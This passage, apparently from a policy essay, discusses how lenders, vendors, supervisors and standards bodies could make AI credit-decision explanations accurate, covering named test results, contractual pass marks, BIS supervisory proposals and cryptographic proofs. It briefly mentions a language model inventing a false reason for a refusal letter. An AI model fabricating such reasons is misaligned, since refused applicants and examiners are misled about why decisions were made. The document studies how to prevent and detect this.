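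The experiment's numbers won't apply outside the laboratory, where a court or regulator first has to find out that an explanation was false. Customers in the experiment also bore the loss from a bad product, whereas in lending the vendor's customer is the lender, and refused applicants bear most of the loss from a false letter. The law would therefore have to hold the lender liable first, and a lender that wanted its vendor to share the cost would have to write that into their contract.

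### Named results and contracts with a pass mark

Buyers could learn which tools are weak from a published test that named each vendor. They couldn't learn this from FinRegLab's results, which were anonymous. The main difficulty would be getting vendors to take part, but a group of large lenders could refuse to consider products from any vendor that declines.

Vendors would soon learn how to score well on the test and tune their products to it. A good result on the test's model is also weak evidence that a product will explain a lender's own model accurately, as LIME's uneven performance showed. A public ranking helps only buyers who want accuracy. If a tender required only that a product had taken part, even the worst performer would meet the requirement.

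A contract can require a test on the model the lender actually uses. In an earlier example, the contract required the predicted risk to fall in at least 95% of cases when the lender corrected the first factor in each explanation. With only 20 cases, a product that is right 90% of the time would have a 39% chance of passing. With 1,000 cases, it would almost never pass. The lender should choose the cases itself, and should also check that correcting the named factors helps more than correcting those the explanation left out. Without these requirements, every vendor could meet the pass mark.

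The contract could also reduce lenders' fear that a check will find problems. In the earlier model, replacing the tool and correcting old letters cost the lender $500,000, so a check was worthwhile only if the chance of being caught exceeded 25%. If the vendor agreed to pay those costs, the threshold would fall to 5%. This offer would be cheap for a vendor that trusted its product but not for a careless one, so buyers could treat it as some evidence of quality. The vendor's payment wouldn't cover damage to the lender's reputation, and a lender that has never thought about faithfulness wouldn't ask for it.

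### What supervisors could demand

Financial supervisors can influence lenders that would never ask for accurate explanations themselves. Black and colleagues note that bank examiners inspect lenders routinely, whether or not they suspect a violation, while the US employment regulator acts almost entirely on complaints. Routine inspection is well suited to explanations because people rarely complain about a false reason that sounds sensible.

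*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) is a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. It suggests, among other things, that supervisors could require institutions to set acceptable standards of explainability for each use, record in validation reports how they met them, and justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one.

The last suggestion resembles a proposal by Rudin to require any organisation that introduces a black-box model to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. Either rule would give lenders a reason to try an interpretable model before dismissing it. A lender could nominally comply with both by building a poor interpretable model and reporting that it performed worse, so an examiner would need to see how much effort went into it.

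Supervisors could also remove the obstacle of vendor secrecy. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that vendors may refuse to explain how their models work, and that supervisors differ on what should happen then. Japan's guidelines allowed validation based on the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates said that banks must not consider a vendor's model fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. The stricter rule gives vendors a commercial reason to explain their models, because they lose the sale if they refuse.

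Some of the paper's other proposals could weaken the demand for accuracy. It suggests requiring several explanation methods because one may not be informative enough, but an institution can have several methods without testing any of them. It also proposes letting institutions use some models that fall slightly short of the explainability standard if those models perform much better than simpler ones. The safeguards it suggests, such as stability tests and human oversight, mostly concern the model's output, so a lender could comply with all of them and still send inaccurate letters.

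A requirement to validate explanations would need to specify the result as well as the paperwork. Black and colleagues cite studies of discrimination and privacy law in which companies took advantage of vague rules to appear compliant without making real changes. A well-written policy would be less likely to satisfy an examiner who reran 50 refusals. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that supervisors will have to train their staff before they can judge what companies submit.

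### Standards and cryptographic proofs

A lender and a vendor may both want a test but disagree about which one to use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) could settle this by specifying a measure, a reference profile and a minimum sample. The terms also need standardizing. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it did so, and point out that NIST uses the two words the other way round.

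A standard would be most useful if it required vendors to achieve a specified result. If it required only a documented testing procedure, a vendor with bad results could still earn a certificate by documenting them, and buyers might stop asking questions once they saw the certificate.

Cryptography can let anyone check a vendor's explanations without seeing its model. The vendor could publish a short code calculated from the model, which would no longer match if anyone altered the model. With each letter to an applicant, it could then supply a mathematical proof that a stated explanation method, applied to that model and the applicant's data, gives the reasons in the letter. This would prevent the vendor from showing an inspector one model and using another, or from letting a language model invent a reason. Producing such proofs takes far more computing than the original calculation, which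 could make them expensive for large models.

A valid proof would show that the vendor ran the method it named, but not that the method gives accurate explanations. In Dulleck and colleagues' terms, it provides verifiability without liability. A lender could use LIME to produce the reasons in its letters and attach a valid proof to each one, yet for a complex model those reasons might be little better than random. It would be more useful for the vendor to prove that the model now making the decisions is the one whose explanations passed an agreed test.
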